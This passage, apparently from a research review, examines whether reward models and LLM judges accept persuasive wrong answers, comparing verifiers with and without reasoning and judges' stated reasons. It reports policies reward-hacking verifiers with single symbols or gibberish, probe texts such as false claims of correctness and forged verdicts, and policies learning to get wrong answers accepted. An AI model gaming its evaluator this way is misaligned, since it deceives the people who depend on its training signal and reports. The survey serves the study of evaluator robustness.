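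Chua and Evans describe an older example with a trained reward model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, gave higher scores to responses that supported the user's opinion than to correct ones.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two trained 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series, both of which return a score without written reasoning. Some of the responses came from policies that had learned to exploit leaked answers. In the mathematics version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as the question's index number, and the policy learned to copy it and supply plausible working. The researchers mixed equal numbers of four kinds of response: correct and incorrect ones that relied on such a hint, and correct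 and incorrect ones that didn't. They then set an acceptance threshold to make the accepted responses as accurate as possible.

Among the accepted responses, the proportion that were correct exceeded the proportion that were hint-free by 9.4 points in mathematics and 7.15 points in code. This gap doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that reward models favour rationalised answers. A judge that assessed correctness perfectly and ignored hints would accept both kinds of correct response, so everything it accepted would be correct and half would be hint-free, a gap of 50 points. The measured gaps are compatible with reward models that just fail to notice hints. Unlike the GPT-4o comparison, this test gives no win rate for one kind of response over the other.

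In a part of the experiment that is more informative about persuasion, the researchers added a one-sentence warning to responses that a detector flagged as probably relying on a hint. The warning said that the response was likely inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making. The reward models then accepted a larger proportion of hint-free responses. Evidently, a single remark about a response can influence a scoring-only reward model even when the response stays the same. The experimenters wrote this warning, but a policy could presumably add favourable remarks to its own responses.

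### Consistency without the problem

Full reasoning may help a wrong answer because trained reward models score how coherent a solution is. In the deletion tests by Xu and colleagues, removing the problem from the input lowered a Llama-based reward model's accuracy by only 3 points when it chose among eight solutions. Accuracy fell even less for two reward models from an earlier Skywork series, which also only gave scores and had no reference answer. For these two, a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest.

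| What the reward model saw | Average accuracy, 1.5B reward model | Average accuracy, 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Problem and solutions | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Solutions without the problem | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Problem, and solutions without their first half | 65.5% | 66.4% |

Both reward models performed worse without the first half of the working than without the problem, even though the final answer was still there. The differences are small, because selection added only 2 or 3 points to begin with, and some of them could be due to chance. But the 1.5B model's full rankings of the solutions on two of the benchmarks also changed less when the problem was deleted than when the first half of the working was. This suggests that the Skywork models relied more on a complete derivation than on the question it was meant to answer. The Llama-based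 model fits this pattern less well, since it lost 3 points with either deletion.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the problem with random ones and left the solution unchanged. This changed the scores more than deleting the problem did, most of all on GSM8K, so the reward models do react when the problem's numbers don't match those in the solution.

If that is how they work, the most persuasive errors should be those that create no clash. In the problem about Randy, Peter and Quincy, a solution that gave Randy 6 pictures instead of 5 would directly contradict the problem. A solution in which Peter drew three *fewer* pictures than Randy would use all the right numbers and could stay consistent after that. Wang's sample of wrongly accepted solutions fits this account, since wrong plans outnumbered calculation errors by more than two to one. But wrong plans may have been the policy's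 most common mistake, in which case they would dominate the sample even if the judge caught both kinds of error at the same rate.

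## Are reward models that reason fooled more often than models that only score?

The evidence is mixed. In one detailed study, most of the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning accepted nonsense far more often than a verifier that gave its verdict directly. But when researchers test the same model with and without reasoning, it is usually harder to mislead when it reasons. Apparently no one has published an experiment that gives one model the same wrong justification in both modes, so it is still unclear whether reasoning protects a judge against a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

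### Verifiers with and without written reasoning

In a study first published in May 2025 and revised in 2026, Huang and colleagues examined training on mathematics problems with known answers, where a verifier (a reward model for this kind of problem) compares the policy's final answer with the correct one. Many developers use a program with fixed rules for this. The three programs in the study almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones, often because of notation. In one case, the policy wrote 45° and the answer key had π/4, the same angle in different units. The programs rejected 12 to 22 per cent of correct answers on the mathematics dataset where they did worst, and 42 to 65 per cent on a set of general science questions.

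A language model can recognise such matches. The researchers tested how reliably by giving language models the responses that one of the programs had not marked correct. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed closely with those of two people who labelled 1,000 examples. The study reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, another name for the true-positive rate.

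The researchers then attacked the verifiers by replacing the policy's answers to 471 problems with thirteen kinds of misleading text. None of the text answered the problem, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table shows some of the results.

| Verifier | Reasons before its verdict? | Precision | Recall | Misleading texts accepted (average of 13 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, briefly | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
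| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes, briefly | 0.80 | 0.55 | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes, at length | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes, at length | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% |

xVerify is what Huang and colleagues call a discriminative verifier. It returns its verdict directly, so it counts as a scoring-only reward model here. The other verifiers are generative, meaning that they write reasoning first. The "distilled" ones learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and R1-Distill-Verifier is a version that the researchers themselves fine-tuned for checking answers.

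The precision and recall figures look low because they cover only the answers the program had failed on. On a full set of responses, every verifier had a precision of at least 0.94.

General-verifier and xVerify-3B had the same precision on real answers, and general-verifier recognised more of the correct ones. But general-verifier also accepted misleading texts almost twenty times as often, so a developer who chose between them on ordinary accuracy would have picked the more vulnerable model.

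### Claims of correctness and meaningless text

Some of the thirteen kinds of text are closer to persuasion than others. Several just claim that the answer is right, and two are meaningless. Most of the rest are forged verdicts, fake system messages or other instructions to the verifier, which are attacks on the software more than attempts to convince it. The rates below are averages of the published rates over all fourteen verifiers that reason.

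| Text in place of an answer | Average of 14 verifiers that reason | xVerify-0.5B | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness with a pretended reason | 24.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Claim of correctness that appeals to an AI's knowledge or analysis | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| A single word of approval | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stray punctuation | 14.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A long string of random characters | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

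A single word of approval rarely fooled the verifiers. Claims of correctness fooled them much more often when they came with an apparent reason, such as that the writer had checked every step or that unnamed theorems proved the answer, even though no step or theorem ever appeared. This is surprising because the verifiers had the correct answer and only had to notice that nothing matched it.

Individual models differed widely from these averages, however. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 78 per cent of the claims with a pretended reason, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted none. These two did better than xVerify on that probe even though they wrote reasoning first, so reasoning alone is evidently not enough to make a verifier easy to fool.

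Larger models generally failed less often. Within the general-purpose Qwen2.5 family, the average failure rate over all thirteen kinds of text fell from 6.2 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2 per cent with 72 billion. But larger models didn't do better on every kind of text. The 32B model accepted 17 per cent of the claims with a pretended reason, while the next smaller and next larger models accepted none. Specialising in mathematics seems to matter more than size. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had an average failure rate of 12 per cent, ten times that of the general model of the same size.

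Fine-tuning had mixed effects. To make R1-Distill-Verifier, Huang and colleagues had the small distilled model write its own checks, then trained it on about 20,000 whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. This raised precision and recall and reduced acceptance of random characters from 21 to 11 per cent, but it increased acceptance of the appeals to an AI's knowledge from 22 to 35 per cent. They selected the checks only by verdict, so some may have contained poor reasoning. Fine-tuning can't be harmful in general, though, because xVerify is also fine-tuned.

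### Two explanations for the difference

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why xVerify was so much more robust. The first is that a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and misleading input can steer that reasoning towards acceptance, whereas xVerify gives its verdict without writing any intermediate text.

The second explanation is that training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones teaches it to ignore everything else, such as style. A generative model learns to produce whole passages, so it may also learn accidental connections between an answer's style and the verdict.

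Only the first explanation makes reasoning itself the cause. The second might apply equally to a model trained on different data or on fewer examples of nonsense. Since xVerify differs from the other verifiers in both respects, the study can't show how much each contributes. A cleaner experiment would train one base model twice on the same examples, once with written checks and once with verdicts alone.

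A rough test using the study's figures counts against the first explanation, that more written reasoning means more to steer. The distilled models failed less often than the instruction-tuned Qwen models from the same families, which reason only briefly, at all four sizes: 12.3 against 23.7 per cent at 1.5B, 8.6 against 22.8 at 7B, 1.6 against 2.2 at 14B, and 1.8 against 2.6 at 32B. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B distilled models from Qwen2.5-Math, and the 14B and 32B ones from the general Qwen2.5 models.

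The type of text matters here too. At 32B, the model with long reasoning accepted almost none of the claims with a pretended reason, compared with 17 per cent for its short-reasoning relative. But it accepted stray punctuation 7 per cent of the time, compared with 2, and random characters 4 per cent of the time, compared with none. Perhaps a model that expects to reason at length tries to find a meaning in text that has none. (The pattern isn't uniform, since at 14B the long-reasoning model was worse on the claims as well. Distillation also changes much more than the length of the reasoning.)

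### What happened when the verifiers supplied the reward

Huang and colleagues also used several verifiers to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. The rule-based program checked each answer first, and the language model judged only the answers the program rejected. Throughout training, GPT-4o, a stronger judge whose verdicts they treated as the truth, scored samples of the policy's answers.

With R1-Distill-Verifier, the reward followed GPT-4o's scores for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had learned to get high rewards by submitting a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. This also happened on a second mathematics dataset and on general science questions, where the trained policy ended up worse than one trained with the rule-based program alone.

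In one published example, the correct answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted only a single punctuation mark used in set notation. In its written reasoning, the verifier wrongly treated the mark as a set containing 0.3, a number that came from the answer key. It then equated a set containing one number with the number itself and concluded that the answers matched.

This did not happen with xVerify-3B. At each of the seven reported checkpoints, the reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and the policy's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 6.9 to 21.7 per cent by step 550. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers who need a language model in the training loop should prefer a discriminative one.

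This is reasonable advice for problems with an answer key, but it rests on one run that continued for only about a hundred steps after the point where the other run went wrong. Two verifiers that reason also worked well in training. The untrained distilled model gave the best average result on the first dataset, with 57.3 per cent compared with 55.0 for the rule-based program. On the second dataset, general-verifier gave the best average result. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained model's flaws, which the probes had already exposed.

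### Why these results don't settle the question of persuasion

All these verifiers had a reference answer. In the example with 0.3, the verifier read that answer into an empty response, which a judge without a reference answer could not do. Such a judge has the harder job of solving the problem or checking the working, and reasoning can help more with that than with matching answers. The advantage that direct verdicts have in matching might therefore shrink or reverse when there is no reference answer.

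The verifiers also had almost no arguments to assess, because the published prompts include the policy's extracted final answer but not its working. A policy could still have put a claim of correctness in place of the answer, and in the probes R1-Distill-Verifier accepted the main kinds of claim 28 to 35 per cent of the time. But the policy mostly learned to output symbols and gibberish, possibly because these are easier to find by chance.

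*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that empty text and real explanations affect judges differently. Fourteen models saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. They rated the proposed answer using one of four labels, from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The explanation changed while the answer stayed the same. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

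| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 76.7% | 19.1 |
| Ordinary justification | 70.3% | 87.4% | 17.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% | 16.9 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% | 17.3 |

Generic explanations that didn't address the question made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and explanations taken from a different question made them much less willing. An explanation had to support the particular answer to persuade the judges. A judge's resistance to generic text is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

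Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical an argument was and how many more wrong answers judges accepted. An ordinary justification worked just as well. Their analysis suggests that explanations mainly make judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, and on average hardly change their ability to tell the two apart. Of the fourteen judges, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The judges differ in size, maker and training, so their ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

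### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off. The study used the same prompts in both modes and, in its basic version, gave the judge no reference answer. The judge saw each pair of responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, in both orders and picked the better response each time.

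Thinking helped most where the choice was hard. It raised the 4B model's accuracy from 60 to 79 per cent on difficult chat responses and from 77 to 96 per cent on reasoning problems. But the benefit depended on the model's ability. The 0.6B model scored below 50 per cent on the difficult chat responses with or without thinking, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then added misleading cues for the 4B model and measured how consistent its verdicts were.

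| Cue | Consistent without thinking | Consistent with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Most people supposedly prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| One response supposedly comes from a known model or an expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant remark, such as one about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| The worse response is longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

These results favour reasoning, but much of the gain isn't resistance to influence. Thinking also raised consistency by almost 5 points when the added remark was about volunteering, which is irrelevant to the judgment. Compared with that remark, the claim about majority opinion lowered consistency by 2.6 points without thinking and 2.0 points with it. The thinking judge may simply be more stable, whatever is added to the prompt. It also wasn't better in every category. On difficult chat responses, the claim about who wrote a response changed its judgments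 slightly more often than those of the judge without thinking.

The length test comes closest to testing persuasion. Another model padded the worse response, which probably made some bad answers look more thorough. Thinking improved consistency by almost 10 points, the largest gain of any cue. But padding a response is different from constructing a good argument for its conclusion.

A DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026). The model decided whether to approve fictional cases after seeing a past case with its recorded outcome. That outcome shifted the model's approval rate by 55 percentage points without thinking, and still shifted it by 37.5 points with thinking. Some of this improvement may only be because thinking made the model stricter, since it also lowered the approval rate from 54 to 25 per cent when there was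 no past case.

Reasoning can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) examined questions that models answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. Two of the most common causes were overanalysing the question and misapplying a general rule. The models were answering questions rather than judging other models' answers, but the same errors could presumably lead a reward model to accept an answer it would otherwise have correctly rejected.

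### Reasoning models compared with their relatives

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared models that always reason with similar models that don't. The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a distilled 70B version of R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on. The models chose between two responses on preference data and picked one of ten options on factual questions. The researchers then added either a claim that most people favoured a wrong option or a statement that gave that option false authority.

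The table averages the published changes in accuracy over four datasets of each type.

| Model | Majority claim, preference data | Majority claim, factual questions | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 points | −3.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | −20.5 | −2.3 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −13.8 |
| Distilled R1 70B (reasons) | −27.8 | −3.0 | −19.8 |

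R1 did better than V3 in all three columns. The distilled model did better than Llama only on preference data, and false authority hurt it more than it hurt Llama. Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models were no more robust than others to majority claims on preference data, but by these averages both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning first, lost the least accuracy, only about 7 points.

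R1's advantage on factual questions may come from its greater knowledge. Before the researchers added any false authority, it answered 94 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for V3, and a model that can already answer correctly gains little by deferring. R1 could still defer when it was less certain. On one chemistry question, its written reasoning reached the right answer, then switched to a wrong one attributed to an impressive source.

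The smaller differences in the table deserve little trust. Without any misleading cue, the distilled model's accuracy on the mathematics questions was 37 per cent in one test and 57 per cent in another. When the baseline varies by 20 points, a 6-point difference between models is hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also report a weakness they call "superficial reflection bias". When they separated two responses with a phrase that imitated hesitation, the reasoning models became more likely to choose the second. A policy could easily learn to write such phrases. But DeepSeek-V3 showed much the same bias without reasoning, so the researchers suspect that the DeepSeek models' training data is at least partly responsible.

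### More reasoning or less

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that more reasoning did not protect judges better, as one might expect it to if reasoning protected them. Ten reasoning models judged 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The judges saw the correct answer and used either their default reasoning effort or a low one.

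The judges were 96.5 per cent accurate at default effort and 96.4 per cent accurate at low effort, with 623 and 644 errors respectively out of 18,000 verdicts at each setting. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that 69.2 per cent of the errors at default effort were acceptances of wrong answers, compared with 66.9 per cent at low effort. That is about 431 mistaken acceptances at each setting. Accuracy was slightly lower at low effort only because the judges rejected more correct answers.

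The number of mistaken acceptances depended far more on the model than on how much it reasoned. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 208 across all its verdicts, and gpt-oss 120b made about 32.

Three features of the experiment limit how far this result generalises. Judges still reasoned at low effort, so the experiment never tested one that didn't reason. They also had the correct answer, so most verdicts required only a comparison, and long reasoning could add little. Finally, the labels came partly from the judges themselves. When at least 90 per cent of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, the study treated the majority verdict as correct. If a convincing wrong answer had fooled nearly all of them, their mistaken verdicts would have been recorded as correct.

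### The missing experiment

A direct test would have one model judge the same wrong answers with and without a full mistaken justification, and would run each version with the model's reasoning switched on and off. The model would have no reference answer. The test would also include correct answers, to show whether reasoning helps the model tell correct answers from wrong ones or only makes it stricter.

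*Can You Trick the Grader?* comes closest to testing this. In a side experiment, rhetoric tended to inflate Qwen2.5-14B's marks more when the model reasoned before scoring. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning protects a judge, but the experiment covered only one judge on one benchmark, and it varied only the rhetoric, not the mistaken working.

Even a direct test could be easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge without reasoning accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers when they come alone and 60 per cent when they come with an argument, and that with reasoning it accepts 10 and 30 per cent. Reasoning halves the judge's mistakes on wrong answers that come with an argument, but adding an argument now triples the acceptance rate instead of doubling it. Someone could therefore describe the reasoning judge as either harder or easier to persuade.

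During training, a policy's incentive to argue for wrong answers depends on how much reward it gains by adding the argument. In this example, the gain in acceptance falls from 30 points to 20 when the judge reasons, so reasoning weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Experiments that train policies against each kind of judge can't replace the direct test, because policies trained against different judges learn to write different answers.

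## Does the judge's written reasoning test the argument or repeat it?

A judge's written reasoning can test the argument or repeat it, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. Judges with similar accuracy differ widely in how often their written reasons identify the faults that human experts found. Training a judge only on its verdicts, which is common practice, can make its reasons emptier while its accuracy improves. There is less evidence on whether the written reasons produce the verdict.

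### Scoring a judge's reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a judge's reasons agree with people's. It uses HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs for which human experts chose the better response and explained why. For 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 broke the explanations into separate points and dropped vague or duplicate remarks, leaving three to seven points per pair. The judge sees the prompt and both responses but no reference answer. It lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.

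Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it makes the same point with the same evidence, and 0 if it contradicts the point or is too vague to locate the fault. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

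$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human points for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, built on the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred response B.

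| Human point | Matched by o3-mini? | Matched by o3? |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3 reported that at least two of A's advertisements were 110 to 120 characters long, which is right (they have 119 and 120). o3-mini instead noted that B had the heading "Under 100 Characters" while A didn't mention a limit. The heading happened to be true, but o3-mini's reason would have been the same if it had been false. This is a judge accepting a claim by restating it, and a policy could earn that approval just by adding a heading.

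### Similar accuracy, different reasons

o3-mini and o3 were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency over all the pairs was 0.205, which Wang and colleagues describe as almost 50 per cent lower than o3's. That puts o3 at about 0.4. Humans gave an average of 4.4 points per pair, of which o3-mini recovered roughly one and o3 nearly two.

Such a gap is possible because a verdict contains so little information. A judge that relies on headings, like a reward model that favours coherent responses, will often agree with the experts, at least until a policy learns to improve only its headings.

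Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere that term usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals, but these results don't involve pretence.

The measure covers only the reasons a judge lists. Both OpenAI models reason privately first, so o3-mini may have counted the characters without reporting it. The measure also doesn't penalise false reasons, as long as the five listed include the right ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a more complete method, splitting a judge's whole critique into any number of single claims, including vague praise and unsupported assertions.

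### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

As with Think-RM and DeepSeek-GRM, developers often reward a judge only for its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this practice wrongly assumes that a model will learn sound evaluation from correct outcomes. Wang and colleagues compared such a reward, worth 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, with one that multiplies it by a score for the reasons:

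$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} P_j\, m_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of human points, $m_j$ is 1 if the judge's $j$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_j$ is the share of the first $j$ reasons that match. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Suppose the verdict is right and the judge matches three of four human points. If the matches are its first three reasons, the reward is (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If they are its third, fourth and fifth, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or about 0.36.

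The researchers trained two Qwen3 models each way and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench contains subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and JudgeBench has difficult problems in areas such as reasoning and mathematics.

| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
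| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The reasons changed more. Verdict-only training reduced rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. On a separate set of creative-writing pairs, verdict-only training reduced it from 0.24 to 0.17, while the combined reward prevented that decline but raised it only to 0.25.

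DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the judges' reasons by type. After verdict-only training, the share that cited specific evidence fell from 94 to 45 per cent, and the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. The researchers suggest in the first version of the paper that the model often chooses a winner and then praises it. (In a training experiment at Google DeepMind, judges' assessments also became shorter and began to echo.) With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared. The two kinds of judge earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the difference.

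Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each version of the 30B judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests, the policy's score rose from 41 to 62 per cent with the verdict-only judge and to 69 per cent with the other. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2 per cent respectively, with overlapping margins of error. A language model also scores Arena Hard, so some of the creative-writing gain could come from persuading that model rather than from better writing.

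### Do better reasons predict better policies?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a larger difference between two judges that write reasons before choosing between two responses. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies within a point of each other on three benchmarks. But when their HelpSteer3 verdicts were correct, their reasons missed the point of a reference explanation in 40 per cent of cases for Qwen3-14B and 59 per cent for RRM-32B. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved on outside tests only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

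Across seven reward models, the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of the gap comes from one model, RRM-32B. Calculated from the published figures for the other six, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for right reasons and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Being right for the right reasons still looks like the better predictor, but six models are too few to be sure.

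Lai and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with and without extra thinking. In three pairs, the thinking version gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts less often. For GPT-5, the rate on HelpSteer3 fell from 20.5 to 11.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, and its rate rose from 24.9 to 29.5 per cent.

### Does the writing produce the verdict?

Good reasons protect a judge only if the verdict depends on them, and training can separate the two. When Wang and colleagues added the rewards for verdict and reasons instead of multiplying them, and gave most of the weight to reasons, the judge did slightly better on the benchmarks. But its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent under the multiplied reward. Reasons that point the other way can't have produced the verdict. (A low rate of contradiction doesn't prove that the reasons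 did produce it, since a judge could decide first and then write reasons to match.)

Stated reasons can also omit what influenced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one response in each pair as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57 per cent of its reasons and still shifted by 32 points, so acknowledging the influence didn't remove it. Both judges had to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have affected it, and the result is weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

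Removing the reasoning is a more direct test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges gave verdicts without explanations. Most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly, so their explanations may have contributed little.

An experimenter can also replace the judge's reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) did this with a judge that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. The researchers had the judge reason under an altered criterion, then substituted that reasoning for the original. This moved the log-odds of the verdict by 2.75 on average, enough to turn a 50 per cent preference into about 94 per cent. The effect was small when they supplied only the beginning of the altered sequence and grew as they supplied more. The reasoning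 clearly affected this judge's verdicts, but the result may not carry over to reasoning in ordinary text.

Whether written reasoning tests an argument depends largely on when the model settles on an answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already decided in its reasoning, so the verdict only copies that decision. The model may settle on an answer even earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict models' final answers from their internal activations before the models wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no such early signal on puzzles that required following a chain of rules, where prediction from the prompt alone was no better than chance.

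Those experiments concern models answering questions, but a similar difference seems likely among judges. When an answer looks right, a judge may reach a verdict at once and then write an assessment that justifies it, but it can't get the result of a long calculation without doing it. To test this, an experimenter could insert a correct recalculation into a judge's assessment of a persuasive wrong answer and let the judge continue. If the verdict didn't change, it didn't depend on the written check.

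### Missing an error and being talked out of it

A judge might accept the solution to the picture problem that ends in 31 because it never adds 5, 8 and 28 in its assessment. It has missed the error, and needs more ability or more room to check. Another judge might add the numbers, get 41, and still accept 31, writing that the solution is carefully set out and must be counting differently. This judge found the error but was persuaded to dismiss it, so it needs something to hold it to its own correct findings.

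Tu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same answer with and without its reasoning, but this gives only part of the evidence. If a judge rejects the answer alone and accepts it with the reasoning, the argument probably changed the verdict, though repeated runs are needed to rule out chance. Even then, the judge may have rejected the answer alone only because it lacked support, without finding the error.

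To show clearly that an argument made a judge abandon a correct verdict, an experiment must first show that the judge reached that verdict without the argument. Kim and Khashabi's experiment on challenged answers comes close, because their models often gave up a correct answer after seeing a mistaken argument. A version for reward models would have the judge check each answer without its justification, then show it the justification only in the cases where it had found the error.

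The judge's written reasoning can help, but what it says and what it leaves out can both mislead. *RAudit* (2026) records a model that agreed a metric was being gamed but still maintained that the policy behind it was valid. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models write court rulings after a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. The error got into only 2.9 per cent of the rulings, but the models explicitly corrected it just 9 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent when the prompt stated their duty to do so. A judge that doesn't mention an error may therefore still have avoided it.

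An assessment can also describe a check that never happened. In one debate run by Elasky and colleagues, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. A critic pointed to that input. The judge drew up a table of test cases that looked like a careful test, but wrongly stated that the program printed 1, citing a special case that the code didn't contain. It accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

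In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a simple classifier that read judges' internal activations picked the better response 84 per cent of the time on RewardBench 2, while the judges' stated verdicts were right 62 per cent of the time. So the activations sometimes contain useful information that the verdicts don't reflect. On JudgeBench the figures were 54 and 52 per cent, so the activations apparently held little extra information there, and the judges may have missed the errors. The classifier learns from labelled examples, though, and might use patterns that the judges don't use to detect errors.

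### Agreeing with people and being right

Rationale consistency measures agreement with human experts, who can be wrong. If the experts miss the flaw in a fluent argument, their list won't include it, and a judge that finds it gets no credit. In training, Wang and colleagues also prompted the judge to predict which response human experts would favour. A judge trained this way might become vulnerable to the same wrong arguments that persuade people.

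One of their examples shows another problem with the matching. A user asked how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and each response recommended a different command-line option. The human experts' list treats the second response's option as real but undocumented. The trained judge wrote that this option didn't exist, but still received credit for matching that point and scored three out of four on the example.

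Lai and colleagues consider a related objection, that several different reasons may be valid for the same preference. They reply that strong models mostly converge on the reference explanations, so the right reasons must be fairly objective. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote those explanations, graded the matches, and got the best score on all three benchmarks, so some of the convergence may reflect habits that language models share. For the human lists, even a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts' lists would match.

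The benchmark gains are a better defence of the measure. JudgeBench labels responses by objective correctness, and both judges improved on it after learning to give reasons more like the experts', so human reasons seem to be a useful guide to correctness, at least on average. A stricter test for persuasive wrong answers would use problems with a known error and give credit only when the judge identifies that error, whether or not a human reviewer spotted it.

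## What do policies learn when convincing the evaluator is rewarded?

Policies mostly learn to get wrong answers accepted. In the two experiments that measured this most directly, judges accepted far more of a policy's answers after training, although no more of the answers were correct. The errors the judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes in tidy solutions, and the policies didn't need flattery or boasts to achieve this.

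### Training for human approval

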